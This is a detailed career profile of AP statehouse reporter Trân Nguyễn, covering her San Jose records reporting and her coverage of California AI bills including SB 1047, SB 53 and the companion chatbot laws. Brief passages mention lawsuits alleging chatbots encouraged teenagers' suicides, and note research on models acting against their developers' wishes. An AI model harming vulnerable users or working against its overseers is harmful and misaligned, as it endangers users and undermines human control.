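# Trân Nguyễn: Career of the Associated Press Statehouse Reporter in Sacramento

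## Education, early newsrooms and the first AP reporting, to the end of 2023

Trân Nguyễn is a journalist who has covered California's state government from Sacramento for the Associated Press (AP) since 2023. She did investigative work at a nonprofit news site in San Jose before the AP hired her to cover bills on housing, homelessness and policing. From 2024 she also covered bills on artificial intelligence, including SB 1047, a bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom that would have set safety requirements for the largest AI models.

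### Statehouse reporting for a wire service

A Statehouse reporter covers a US state's legislature, governor and agencies, and spends much of the job following bills. In California, a legislator introduces a bill in the Assembly or the Senate, committees hold hearings on it and often amend it, and then the full chamber votes. The other chamber repeats the process. A bill that passes both goes to the governor, who signs it, vetoes it or lets it become law without a signature. Reporters write about bills at whichever stages matter to readers. When legislators "advance" a bill in a headline, they have usually passed it through one committee or one chamber, and many such bills never become law.

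The AP began as a cooperative of five New York City newspapers, according to *Sophie Austin*, a profile of one of Nguyễn's Sacramento colleagues by the journalist-placement programme Report for America. An AP reporter writes a wire story once, and outlets around the country run it, often under their own headlines. On 10 October 2023, the Long Beach Post and Fortune each ran a story under Nguyễn's byline about a new state law on involuntary treatment, according to their author pages, *Trân Nguyễn, Associated Press* and *Trân Nguyễn*. The Long Beach Post's headline was "Newsom signs bill expanding who can be forced into mental health treatment", while Fortune's began "California cracks down on homelessness crisis with new law". Because each outlet's editors may have written its headline, the difference in tone doesn't show how Nguyễn herself framed the law.

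Readers also cannot expect to find her opinion of the law elsewhere. AP's Statement of News Values and Principles (2024) tells employees to "refrain from declaring their views on contentious public issues in any public forum", because such opinions may damage AP's reputation as an unbiased source of news. AP's earlier guidelines (2013) already encouraged staff to be active on social networks but not to express personal opinions on controversial issues.

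In May 2021 the AP dismissed a 22-year-old reporter named Wilder, who had worked in its Phoenix office for a little over two weeks, for breaking its social media rules. Fortune (2021) reported that the AP's news leaders then asked for staff volunteers to suggest changes, and acknowledged a belief among employees that the restrictions fell hardest on journalists of colour, LGBTQ journalists and others who often feel attacked online. The AP kept its ban on opinion after that review. Its social media guidelines, which date from 2022, still bar staff from displaying political preferences (AP, 2024). Employees who share someone else's opinionated post for reporting purposes must add words that make clear the opinion is not theirs. Those who follow politicians or political causes must try to connect with accounts on all sides of an issue, and should not repeatedly "like" material with one point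 of view.

These rules rule out most of the usual evidence of what Nguyễn thinks about a bill, whether on homeless encampments or AI. Her silence is compatible with any view, and a list of the accounts she follows would mostly show whether she complies with her employer's policy. Quotations in her articles give the opinions of the people she interviewed. The rules do allow her to talk about her career and craft, as she did on the podcast The Journalism Salute (2022) in November 2022, a few months before she joined the AP.

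### Oregon and Missouri

Nguyen is a very common surname, and hers appears in print both with and without its Vietnamese accents. The Journalism Salute podcast used the accented spelling for a reporter at San José Spotlight, a San Jose news site where her bylines read "Tran Nguyen". Talking Biz News, a trade site that covers business journalists, then announced that the Tran Nguyen of San José Spotlight had joined the AP. Together, the two notices establish that the Spotlight reporter and the AP reporter are the same person, so outlet and place are a safer test of authorship than the name alone.

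Report for America's *Tran Nguyen*, a profile from her time in San Jose, gives the fullest account of her training. She comes from Saigon and holds a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Oregon. According to Talking Biz News, she was a senior reporter at the Emerald Media Group as a student, covering crime and the courts, student government, housing and construction. The company publishes the Daily Emerald, a student news organisation founded in 1900, and is independent of the university, according to its *Week of Welcome* (2024). Housing and crime were also among the subjects the AP later assigned to her.

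She also covered city hall for two newspapers in southern Oregon, the Ashland Tidings and the Mail Tribune. Neither Report for America nor Talking Biz News gives dates for this job. Articles on the old Tidings website are poor evidence for the dates, because a byline there may not belong to the person it names. The Tidings shut down in 2023 after nearly 150 years, but new articles kept appearing on its former site almost daily. *Ashland*, a page from the public broadcaster OPB, calls it a "zombie newspaper".

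Nguyễn earned her master's degree in data journalism from the University of Missouri. Data journalists find stories by analyzing records and numbers as well as by interviewing people. While studying, she covered schools and made graphics for the Columbia Missourian, which Report for America describes as student-run. She also worked as a graduate research assistant on a study comparing how readers experience digital and print news. When The Journalism Salute invited her to pay tribute to other journalists, she chose Damon Kiesow of the University of Missouri and Sisi Wei, then editor-in-chief of The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology.

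### San José Spotlight

Nguyễn started as an intern at San José Spotlight, a nonprofit site founded in 2019 that covers local government and business in San Jose and the rest of Santa Clara County. Nguyễn reported there on businesses, schools and city and county government, and stayed on through Report for America. This national nonprofit helps place reporters on beats "that don't get enough coverage", according to inewsource (2022), a San Diego newsroom that hired two of them. MPR News (2021) described its own recruit's placement in Minnesota as a one-year term with the chance of a second.

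Nguyễn covered San Jose's Vietnamese communities. According to Report for America, the city has more Vietnamese residents than any other outside Vietnam, with more than 180,000 making up 11% of the population. The 180,000 figure may describe a wider area, since 11% of San Jose's roughly one million people is about 110,000. Even 110,000 people is a large community for an English-language newsroom to cover without a Vietnamese speaker, and Nguyễn is bilingual. The Journalism Salute noted that she grew up in a place where most of the media was state-sponsored.

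Some of her stories came directly from that assignment. Local News Matters, a Bay Area site that carries Spotlight's work, republished her May 2022 report on an observance of "Black April", the day Vietnamese communities abroad remember the fall of Saigon. That October, she reported on protesters who disrupted a Vietnamese event during the race for mayor. She also reported on subjects outside that beat, and her work on the mayor's email had the largest consequences.

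In July 2021 Nguyễn reported that Sam Liccardo, then mayor of San Jose, had directed a resident to write to his private email account instead of his government one. The resident, a homeless advocate named Scott Largent, wanted to send Liccardo information about a former police officer but worried that others could obtain his messages through a public records request. "I'm going to delete this email from my government account," the mayor answered, and gave him a Gmail address. San José Spotlight's *San Jose mayor uses private email to skirt public records law* compared a copy of the thread obtained by the newsroom with the city's response to Spotlight's own records request, which should have produced the same messages. The city had turned over none of them. After officials learned that Spotlight had copies, a member of the mayor's staff conceded that the city had "prematurely closed out" the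 request without asking Liccardo to search his personal account.

The comparison established the facts of the exchange more clearly than whether the city had acted legally. California's Supreme Court had ruled in 2017, in another case against San Jose, that messages about public business are public records even on a private account. In a defence that Nguyễn added after publication, the city said that its retention policy did not require officials to keep every email, and that withholding this one protected a resident who feared retaliation. On the privacy point, Glen Smith, an attorney at the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, said the law already allowed the city to black out a whistleblower's name, so nobody needed to delete anything.

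Spotlight's lawyer then demanded the rest of the mayor's private email, and the city released nearly 1,600 pages from June and July 2021. Nguyễn analyzed them in *San Jose releases Liccardo's private emails*, the clearest example of her data training. She found that Liccardo sent and received hundreds of emails about city business through Gmail each month, and that senior advisers often wrote to him only at that account. The correspondence also involved lobbyists, Google executives and White House officials. By her count, officials had invoked "deliberative process privilege", which shields the internal discussion behind a decision, about 100 times, and had blacked out names, addresses and other personal details more than 200 times. Liccardo told her that the city's Outlook system was slow and unreliable, and denied any violation of the records act.

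San José Spotlight and the First Amendment Coalition sued the city and Liccardo in February 2022. The complaint cited the exchange with Largent as an example of the city's conduct, according to First Amendment Coalition's *Mayor's use of private email to maintain secrecy at issue in lawsuit*. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *California newsroom, free speech group get $500,000 in public records lawsuit* (2023) reports that in July 2023 a judge ordered the city to release hundreds of pages it had improperly withheld. In August he ruled that Liccardo and the city had broken transparency laws by failing to explain how they had searched Liccardo's private communications. In November the council approved $500,000 for the plaintiffs' legal fees, and Liccardo complained that the money would encourage "gotcha" lawsuits. The rulings bear out the main charge in Nguyễn's first article, that the city had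 not disclosed what it should have. She had left for the AP by the time the judge issued them.

Nguyễn's reporting on homeless deaths relied largely on advocates. In December 2021 she wrote that Santa Clara County had passed 200 homeless deaths for the year, up from 196 in 2020, a figure she called staggering. Local News Matters (2021) republished the story. She had visited a peace centre in downtown San Jose, where volunteers were painting foam tombstones for an annual memorial, each with the name of someone who had died without a home. She also took the photographs. About 141 of the dead were seniors. Advocates supplied the 2021 count, which was not yet final, and one named drug overdoses as a leading cause of death. The article quotes no medical examiner or county official. It is good evidence of what people working in the camps were seeing, but weaker evidence of the exact number of deaths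 and their causes.

She returned to the subject in September 2022, when she reported 14 deaths on the streets in that month alone and warned in *Fourteen people died on San Jose streets* that the county might be heading for another record. Other stories from the second half of that year, which Local News Matters also carried, covered thousands of vacant properties in San Jose, the county's decision to scrap its design for a new jail, and a mental health system that county supervisors called "fundamentally broken". At some point in this period her title changed to investigative reporter, which both The Journalism Salute and Talking Biz News used. Housing, homelessness, jails and mental health made up a large part of her local work before she covered them in Sacramento.

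### The move to the AP

The hiring notice at Talking Biz News is undated, but her bylines indicate that she moved from Spotlight to the AP between mid-January and mid-April 2023. Her latest known Spotlight stories, on a recycling company's lawsuit against San Jose and a ban on natural gas in new buildings in nearby Milpitas, appeared at Local News Matters on 18 January 2023. Her earliest known AP byline, on PBS News' *Trân Nguyễn, Associated Press*, is dated 13 April without a year, but the item places the events on a Thursday, and 13 April fell on a Thursday in 2023.

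That April story reported that California lawmakers had cancelled their session after police said a man had made "credible threats" against the Capitol. According to the authorities, he had fired a gun from his car the night before while driving through two Sacramento suburbs. The story fell outside Nguyễn's announced assignment, which was to cover legislation on housing, homelessness and law enforcement.

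Her AP stories on those subjects in 2023 covered policies at different stages. On 31 May the Long Beach Post ran "California advances fentanyl bills on prevention, increased penalties", which she wrote with her colleague Adam Beam. The bills had not yet become law, and legislators were weighing two approaches to the opioid, preventing overdoses and punishing dealers more heavily. Her story on October's involuntary treatment law covered a measure the governor had signed. Two days after that story, Fortune carried her article on Newsom and the "Yes in God's backyard" movement, which seeks to let churches and other religious bodies build housing on their land.

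Nguyễn also reported on court cases. In June she covered a ruling by the state's high court that California police are not immune from certain misconduct lawsuits. On 20 September she reported on a dispute in Sacramento, where Thien Ho, the county district attorney, had sued over the city's homelessness crisis and what he called a "collapse into chaos". Angry residents filed a separate suit. In such lawsuits, judges decide what a government owes to people in encampments and to those who live beside them, a question legislators also address through bills.

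It is harder to judge how much of her time she spent on the three assigned subjects. Of the seven stories from 2023 on Fortune's author page, only three fit the assignment: the Sacramento lawsuits, the treatment law and the housing on religious land. The others cover paid sick leave (with Sophie Austin), water projects (with Beam), a settlement with Walmart over online sales of brass knuckles, and the advertising revenue of technology companies. All three of her 2023 stories on the Long Beach Post's page fit. A business magazine and a city newspaper choose different stories from the same wire, so neither page represents all her work. The two lists do show that, within weeks of her arrival, she was writing well outside the subjects in the hiring notice.

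On 3 May 2023, Fortune published Nguyễn's story on the California Journalism Preservation Act, filing it under technology with a headline about forcing "Big Tech" to share advertising revenue with local news organisations. The bill would have required large online platforms to pay publishers part of their advertising revenue, on the premise that journalism funded by others helped the platforms earn it. The subject was unusual for an AP reporter because the news outlets that receive AP stories were among those that could have gained from the bill. It was also an early case on her beat of Sacramento legislators trying to regulate some of the world's largest technology companies, many of them based in California. In August 2024, a deal on funding for journalism and AI replaced the proposal.

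## AI bills become part of the beat, 2024

On 3 January 2024, the day California's legislators returned to work, Fortune ran *Gavin Newsom tackles a $68 billion deficit*, a preview of the session by Nguyễn and Adam Beam. Nguyễn and Beam (2024) expected decisions on AI and the state budget to dominate the year. Fortune's headline listed AI among the governor's problems, alongside the deficit and "the Hollywood implosion", but the article described legislators preparing the AI rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wanted to prohibit AI systems that discriminate against people, having failed with a similar bill in 2023. Her colleague Ash Kalra wanted to free actors from vaguely worded contracts that let studios make digital copies of them. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, planned a safety framework for the whole industry, aimed at dangers such as AI-generated bioweapons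 and cyberattacks. His bill, which Nguyễn and Beam called "still light in details", became SB 1047.

The preview ended with a list of bills left over from 2023, including some on the subjects the AP had hired her to cover. One would have subsidised housing for seniors and another would have banned homeless encampments near schools and parks.

For the next three months she wrote mostly about other things. PBS NewsHour's list of her stories for March and April includes a ballot measure on homelessness, an audit of the state's homelessness programmes and an obituary of the sculptor Richard Serra. Her next AI story, which Fortune published on 19 April, had four AP reporters in the byline. According to a note at the end, Nguyễn and two others "contributed" from their own state capitals, which leaves Jesse Bedayn as the main writer.

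*First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) examined bills against bias in AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a flat or medical care. The bills would have required companies to write "impact assessments" describing how a system figures in a decision, what data it uses and how it might discriminate. Companies in Colorado and Connecticut wouldn't have had to submit these assessments routinely, but they would have had to tell the state's attorney general if they themselves found discrimination. Unions and academics objected to relying on companies to report it. Nguyễn probably contributed two details about California, although the note doesn't say who reported what. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the California bill because it feared that assessments could become public in lawsuits. The software company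 Workday endorsed the bill after legislators removed a provision that would have let citizens sue.

### State agencies and the May bills

*California to tap generative AI tools to increase services access* (2024), dated 9 May, was Nguyễn's first AI story of the year under her name alone. She reported that Newsom's administration had made agreements with five companies to develop generative AI tools, which produce new text, audio or images, for public agencies. State workers would test the tools for six months, and the companies would receive $1 for their proposals. The transportation department wanted help analyzing traffic. The tax department, whose call centre had taken more than 660,000 calls the year before, wanted a tool that would listen to calls and find the relevant part of the tax code for the worker. The department's director, Nick Maduros, told her "we're out $1" if the tool failed.

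Both people she quoted by name worked for the state. She herself added the cautionary example of a chatbot that New York City had built for small businesses, which had advised companies to break the law.

Three weeks later, her report *California's push for measures targeting AI discrimination and deepfakes* (30 May 2024) covered bills that had passed one chamber the week before and still needed to pass the other. One would have made AI developers assess their models for bias and allowed fines of $10,000 per violation. Another would have banned "materially deceptive" election deepfakes in mailers, robocalls and television advertisements from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it. She explained that AI-generated robocalls imitating President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary had prompted concern. Other legislators wanted to let prosecutors pursue people for AI-generated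 images of child sexual abuse that depicted no real child, which existing law did not allow.

The report also describes Wiener's safety bill, without giving its number or naming him. Nguyễn wrote that the bill would require a "kill switch" and guardrails on "extremely large" systems that might produce instructions for disasters causing at least $500 million in damage, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. She quoted only two people, Newsom and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises legislators. Rice argued that California was better placed than New York to regulate AI because it already had strong privacy laws. The report includes no comments from opponents of any of the bills, but Nguyễn included opponents in her July story on SB 1047.

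Several outlets ran the report, again under different headlines. Fortune's headline described California's measures as "set to pave the way for regulations across the U.S", while Nguyễn had written that they "could pave the way". The Fortune, KION and KQED copies open with the same sentences, so the more confident forecast came from Fortune's headline, not from Nguyễn. PBS NewsHour's headline made no prediction: "California advances measures targeting AI discrimination and sexually abusive deepfakes". The Central Coast broadcaster KION used nearly the same one, *California advances measures targeting AI discrimination and deepfakes*. KQED's headline, *California Lawmakers Introduce Measures to Fight AI Discrimination, Deepfakes*, is the least accurate, since legislators had introduced the bills months earlier and already voted on them.

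### SB 1047 and the journalism deal

Nguyễn gave SB 1047 its own story on 2 July, the day of a planned vote. Nguyễn (2024), in *California is eyeing legislation*, reported that the bill would require AI companies to test their systems and add safety measures so that nobody could manipulate them "to wipe out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons". It would also create a state agency to oversee developers and allow the attorney general to take violators to court. The rules would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to Nguyễn, no model had yet reached that threshold.

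She attributed the warnings to unnamed "experts", who "say" such scenarios "could be possible in the future". The wording is cautious about likelihood and timing, but readers cannot tell who the experts were or how many disagreed. She could have named supporters of the bill such as the AI entrepreneur Ari Kagan, who told lawmakers in July that it was needed to prevent an AI disaster like Chernobyl, according to CalMatters (2024), a news site that covers California government. Nguyễn described the danger of people misusing a powerful model, but not that of a model acting against its developers' wishes, which AI safety researchers also study.

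In the July story, Wiener defended the bill, saying it concerned "incredibly large and powerful models" that did not exist yet but soon would. Nguyễn also quoted a letter from Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, who argued that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Anyone can download and adapt open-source models. Meta and Google said the state should regulate people who exploit AI systems for harm instead of the developers, and the Chamber of Commerce warned that companies might leave. Supporters answered that California had waited too long to regulate social media. Outlets again gave the same story different headlines. Fortune's mentioned the electric grid and chemical weapons, both from her first sentence, while ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* had a headline that ended with "tech firm opposition".

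In August she returned to the advertising revenue bill she had first covered in May 2023. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the bill, had dropped it for an agreement with technology companies. Nguyễn (2024) reported in *Taxpayers and tech companies will help fund journalism and AI research* that the state and the companies would together pay about $250 million over five years to support California newsrooms and create an AI research programme. The industry had fought the original bill hard, and in April Google had temporarily removed news sites from some people's search results.

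A newspaper publishers' association, OpenAI and Google's parent company supported the agreement. The Media Guild of the West, which represents journalists, condemned it, and the leader of the state Senate, Mike McGuire, said it offered newsrooms too little. Wicks's office could not immediately tell Nguyễn how much would go to AI. A later AP story, ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news*, reported that journalism would receive $110 million from Google and $70 million from the state, while the AI research programme would receive another $70 million from Google, or 28% of the total.

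OpenAI, one of the deal's supporters, pays for access to part of the AP's text archive under a licensing and technology agreement. The AP disclosed the agreement at the end of its September story on the SB 1047 veto. Fortune's copy of the August story has no such disclosure, though Fortune may have removed one.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported the next day. ABC News published the AP's account, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, without a byline. It isn't certain that Nguyễn wrote it, although it repeats the electric grid passage from her July story almost word for word. According to the account, Wiener had amended the bill to win over Anthropic, an AI company. He removed the penalty of perjury, limited the attorney general's power to sue and narrowed the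 duties of the new agency. Devon Mathis, a Republican who voted for the bill, said Big Tech should have to follow "some kind of a rule". Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the bill had more in common with *The Terminator* than with the real world.

Nguyễn's story on that final week rounded up the AI bills that had passed. Fortune dated it 1 September, but she must have written it earlier, because she referred to the legislature's deadline on Saturday 31 August as still to come. Legislators had voted to ban state and local agencies from replacing call centre workers with AI, an issue she had covered in May, when Maduros told her that the call centre tool would assist state workers and not replace them. They had also approved protections for voice actors and audiobook performers, and a requirement that technology companies give users tools for detecting AI-generated material.

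The safety passage in *California lawmakers pass bills to ban deepfakes and set safety measures* (Nguyễn, 2024) is the weakest part of her coverage of SB 1047. She wrote that California could become the first state with "sweeping safety measures on large AI models", then described the legislation as requiring developers to disclose their training data, partly to prevent "future catastrophic disasters". In her 30 May report, she had described training-data disclosure and safety rules for very large models as separate proposals. The round-up leaves out the testing and safety measures at the centre of SB 1047. An editor may have cut a sentence distinguishing the two bills, but anyone who read only this story would misunderstand what the governor had to decide.

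### Deepfake laws and the veto

At an AI conference in San Francisco on 17 September, Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes. The first took effect immediately. It banned creating and publishing false election material in the months around a vote, including material about election workers and voting machines, and allowed people to sue for damages. The second required large platforms to remove deceptive material starting in 2025, and the third required campaigns to disclose their use of AI. The creator of a video with an altered recording of Kamala Harris's voice sued over the first two the same day.

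In *2 of California's 3 new deepfake laws are being challenged in court* (2024), Nguyễn gave the legal argument more room than she had given the opposition in her May survey. Theodore Frank, the creator's lawyer, told her that the laws would force social media companies to "censor and harass people". The governor's office replied that the laws did not ban parody. Nguyễn also reported that the main law exempted parody and satire, but Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, who wrote it, said that creators had to mark such videos as digitally altered. The exemption evidently depended on this label, and the state and its critics disagreed about whether requiring it was censorship. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that a court might need several days to order a video's removal, by which time most of the damage could be done.

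The challenge largely succeeded. In early October, a judge blocked one of the laws, according to Fortune (2024), which identified the creator as YouTuber Christopher Kohls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the court later struck down the law aimed at platforms.

On Sunday 29 September, Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Nguyễn wrote the AP's story, which PBS NewsHour lists under her name. The Independent and ABC News both ran it as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* (2024). The Independent's byline drops the accented vowels and reads "Trn Nguyn". ABC News' copy is the fullest but has no byline.

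By then the bill required companies to test their models and publish their safety protocols, and it protected whistleblowers. Newsom said he rejected it because it regulated models by their size, regardless of how people used them. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Nobody in the story argues in response that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous wherever its owner deploys it, because someone could use it to build weapons. Wiener instead argued that companies' voluntary safety commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

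Nguyễn again attributed the electric grid and chemical weapons scenarios to unnamed experts, but she named Daniel Kokotajlo as a source for the related claim that models might cross the $100 million threshold within a year. Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April over what he saw as its disregard for AI risks, pointed to the industry's growing investment and called it "incredibly risky" for private companies to hold such power unaccountably. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill and said it would "kill California tech". Newsom announced that the state would instead develop safeguards with several experts, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

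Fortune's own report on the veto differs from the AP's on one point. Nguyễn counted Anthropic among the bill's proponents, but Brice (2024) wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. According to the AP's August story, Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". That assessment was favourable, but "proponent" overstates how firm it was.

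Wiener promised in Nguyễn's story to keep pressing the issue. Newsom signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026).

On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed two bills on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Nguyễn (2024) covered them in *California governor signs 2 bills to protect children*. The bills closed the gap she had described in May. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that an image showed a real child, and the offence would be a felony, according to the AP text at Newsday. Both bills had overwhelming bipartisan support. Assemblymember Marc Berman, who wrote one of them, argued that AI-generated images also harm real children, because developers train the systems on photographs of actual abuse.

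### The size of the change

AI became a larger part of Nguyễn's work during 2024, judging roughly by her author page at Fortune. Of the 15 stories Fortune published from 9 May to 30 September 2024, seven concern AI, counting the one on the deal on journalism and AI research. Of the previous 15 on the page, from May 2023 to April 2024, only the joint April report is mainly about AI, although the January preview gave AI and the budget equal prominence.

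Fortune favours business subjects, so its list probably overstates the share of her time she spent on AI. But it also omits her most prominent AI story of the year, the SB 1047 veto, because Fortune ran its own story. PBS, a general broadcaster, listed six of her stories from the same months in 2024. Three were about AI, a proportion close to Fortune's, though the sample is small. Neither list shows whether the AP formally added AI to her assignment or whether she covered it because legislators had proposed dozens of AI bills that year.

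The AI stories don't appear to have displaced her other reporting. Fortune published 14 of her stories on other subjects, including the preview, in the eleven and a half months to April 2024, or about 1.2 a month. From May to September it published eight in under five months, or about 1.7 a month. In June she covered a retail-theft ballot measure funded by big chain stores, and a clash among legislators over tougher penalties for shoplifting. On 16 August she reported that Newsom had signed ten bills on theft, including smash-and-grab robberies. She also covered his July order on removing homeless encampments and his appearance in August at the clearing of one in Los Angeles. On 28 September, the day before the SB 1047 veto, Fortune ran her story on Newsom's veto of a bill to make new cars beep at speeding drivers.

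## Later reporting and the latest known bylines, 2025 and 2026

In the first week of October 2024, Fortune ran two more of Nguyễn's stories on Newsom's decisions. One was about a ban on "sell by" food labels, and the other was about an exception to California's last call for a single bar in the Los Angeles Clippers' new arena. Fortune's page then lists nothing by her until 12 February 2025, the month after the Los Angeles wildfires. Her next four stories there were all about home insurance.

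### Insurance, budgets and redistricting

The first of the four was about the state's insurer of last resort, which sells policies to owners whom private companies turn away. Two others covered State Farm's request to charge homeowners more because of the fires. In March the state's regulator was considering an increase of 22% for a million customers, and in May the state allowed 17%. Between those two stories, Nguyễn reported on lawsuits that accused insurance companies of colluding to drop customers in fire-prone areas "suddenly and simultaneously". When the AP hired her, it named housing as one of her subjects but not insurance, which is closely related.

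Nguyễn also continued to cover the state budget. At the start of 2024, she and Adam Beam had reported on a $68 billion deficit. In May 2025 she reported that the state faced a $12 billion deficit and that Newsom wanted to freeze access to a health programme for immigrants without legal status. In July she and Devi Shastri, an AP colleague, reported that three states run by Democrats were saving money by cutting these immigrants' access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Fortune's headline for the story quoted a warning that "people are going to die".

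From August 2025, much of Nguyễn's published work concerned the fight over congressional districts, including six of the ten stories that PBS News listed under her name between 3 July and 12 November. On 14 August Newsom announced a special election on a new map of California's US House districts, which he hoped would win Democrats five more seats in 2026 and offset a Republican redrawing in Texas. A week later the legislature approved the election, mostly along party lines. On 29 October Nguyễn reported on conservative voters in Northern California who feared that the map would leave them with less representation. Voters approved the map on 4 November, and the next day she covered the Republican lawsuit against it.

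The sixth story was about a Democratic legislator in Texas who stayed overnight in the state's House chamber. Republicans had told returning Democrats they could leave the floor only if they accepted round-the-clock surveillance by state police. The story is unusual for a Sacramento reporter. PBS doesn't name co-authors on that page, so Nguyễn may have written only part of it.

She still covered her original subjects. On 20 September PBS carried her story on a California law that bans most law enforcement officers from covering their faces during operations. Legislators passed it after masked federal agents made mass arrests in immigration raids in Los Angeles.

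Fortune published four of Nguyễn's stories in the first five months of 2026. In January, she and two colleagues reported the death of Doug LaMalfa, a California congressman, which cut the Republican lead in the House. In March, she shared a byline on a story about Newsom's support for renaming Cesar Chavez Day after allegations of abuse. On 7 May, Fortune ran her story on the race to succeed Newsom. The headline, quoting someone else's word, described a 43-year-old former technology executive as the only "sane" Democrat Silicon Valley saw in the race. This is presumably Matt Mahan, since Fortune labelled the picture "mahan". He won the 2022 race for mayor of San Jose, which Nguyễn had covered for San José Spotlight. On 15 May, Fortune published her story on Newsom's $350 billion budget.

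### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Nguyễn wrote the AP's report, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). The trade news site Broadband Breakfast published it with a credit line that lists "Tran Nguyen of the Associated Press" as the writer and another reporter, Matt O'Brien, as a contributor. The name is spelled without accents, as it was in her Spotlight years, but the outlet and the Sacramento dateline both fit. The evidence that she wrote this report is stronger than the evidence that she wrote the AP's August 2024 account of the SB 1047 vote.

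She reported that SB 53 makes AI companies adopt and publish safety protocols for their most advanced models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, sets up a public computing cloud for researchers and carries a fine of $1 million per violation. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 injuries or deaths, while in her May 2024 report on the earlier bill, a disaster meant at least $500 million in damage. Her examples for SB 53 were a bioweapon, a disabled bank system and a hacked power grid, which all involve people misusing a model, as her 2024 examples did.

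SB 53 applies to models above a "frontier" threshold, which is based on how many calculations their computers perform. This is a measure of size, and Newsom had objected when he vetoed SB 1047 that it regulated models by their size. Nguyễn writes that the people who drafted the rules consider the threshold imperfect, but explains the veto only by saying that Newsom sided with technology companies, which had found the bill too rigid. Readers who hadn't followed the bill in 2024 would not learn that Newsom had now accepted a kind of test he had criticised a year earlier.

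The report also gives little space to the law's opponents. It quotes Newsom, Wiener and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who all praise the law. It mentions "some tech companies" that wanted Congress to legislate instead, but quotes none of them. Her July 2024 story on SB 1047 had quoted a Meta vice president at some length. The new report does give the federal background that made the companies' argument matter. President Trump had announced a plan in July to remove "onerous" AI regulations, and Republicans in Congress had tried and failed to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

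In its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would help innovation. Nguyễn reported, without endorsing, Newsom's claim that the law wouldn't hurt the industry. Near the end of her article, she noted that the state now used generative AI to address highway congestion, which she had reported as a proposed trial in May 2024.

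### The chatbot decisions of 13 October 2025

Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, the narrower of two bills about companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold continuing, personal conversations with their users. He vetoed the stricter bill, AB 1064. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, called the two bills "dueling proposals".

*Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens* (Nguyễn, 2025) reported that the law requires platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, and to repeat the reminder every three hours for minors. Companies must also keep a protocol for preventing self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nguyễn described two lawsuits as background. A Florida mother was suing Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who had formed what she described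 as an abusive relationship with a chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in taking his own life. Citing the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, Nguyễn also reported that technology companies and their coalitions had put $2.5 million or more into fighting the year's AI bills during the session's first six months.

The story misnames ChatGPT, saying that California's attorney general had "serious concerns" about OpenAI's "flagship chatbot, OpenAI". Other copies of the AP's coverage that day repeat the mistake.

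Fortune's copy quotes nobody who thought the law too weak. A fuller version, the Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, quotes James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that the law "provides minimal protections" and was "basically a Nothing Burger" after pressure from the industry. It also includes OpenAI's praise for the law. Fortune may have cut both comments or published an earlier draft, so the missing criticism is weak evidence about how Nguyễn handled the dispute.

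Newsom vetoed AB 1064 a few hours after the signing. Newsday, a Canadian privacy association and others carried the AP's story on the veto. The association's copy has no byline, but much of its background matches Nguyễn's story on the signing word for word. She probably wrote at least those parts, though nothing in the copy indicates that she wrote the rest.

According to the Associated Press, the bill would have banned companies from offering AI chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots wouldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. It covered systems that simulate a "humanlike relationship" by keeping users' personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. Newsom said he supported the bill's aim but that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors'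 use of these products.

His objection depends on how much certainty the bill demanded. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the test more exactly than the AP did. A company could have offered a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of the harmful conduct. Developers of general-purpose language models can make such conduct rare but would find it much harder to show that nobody could foresee it, and a cautious company might well have barred minors. Supporters of the bill could reply that children shouldn't have a product that fails this test. Steyer came close to saying so when he called the chatbots "dangerous — and even deadly".

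The industry argued that the bill would also take away AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. The AP reported this claim and the bill's definition of the systems it covered, but did not compare them. A tutor that remembers a pupil and asks how she is feeling might fall under the definition, but a program that only screens for dyslexia probably would not.

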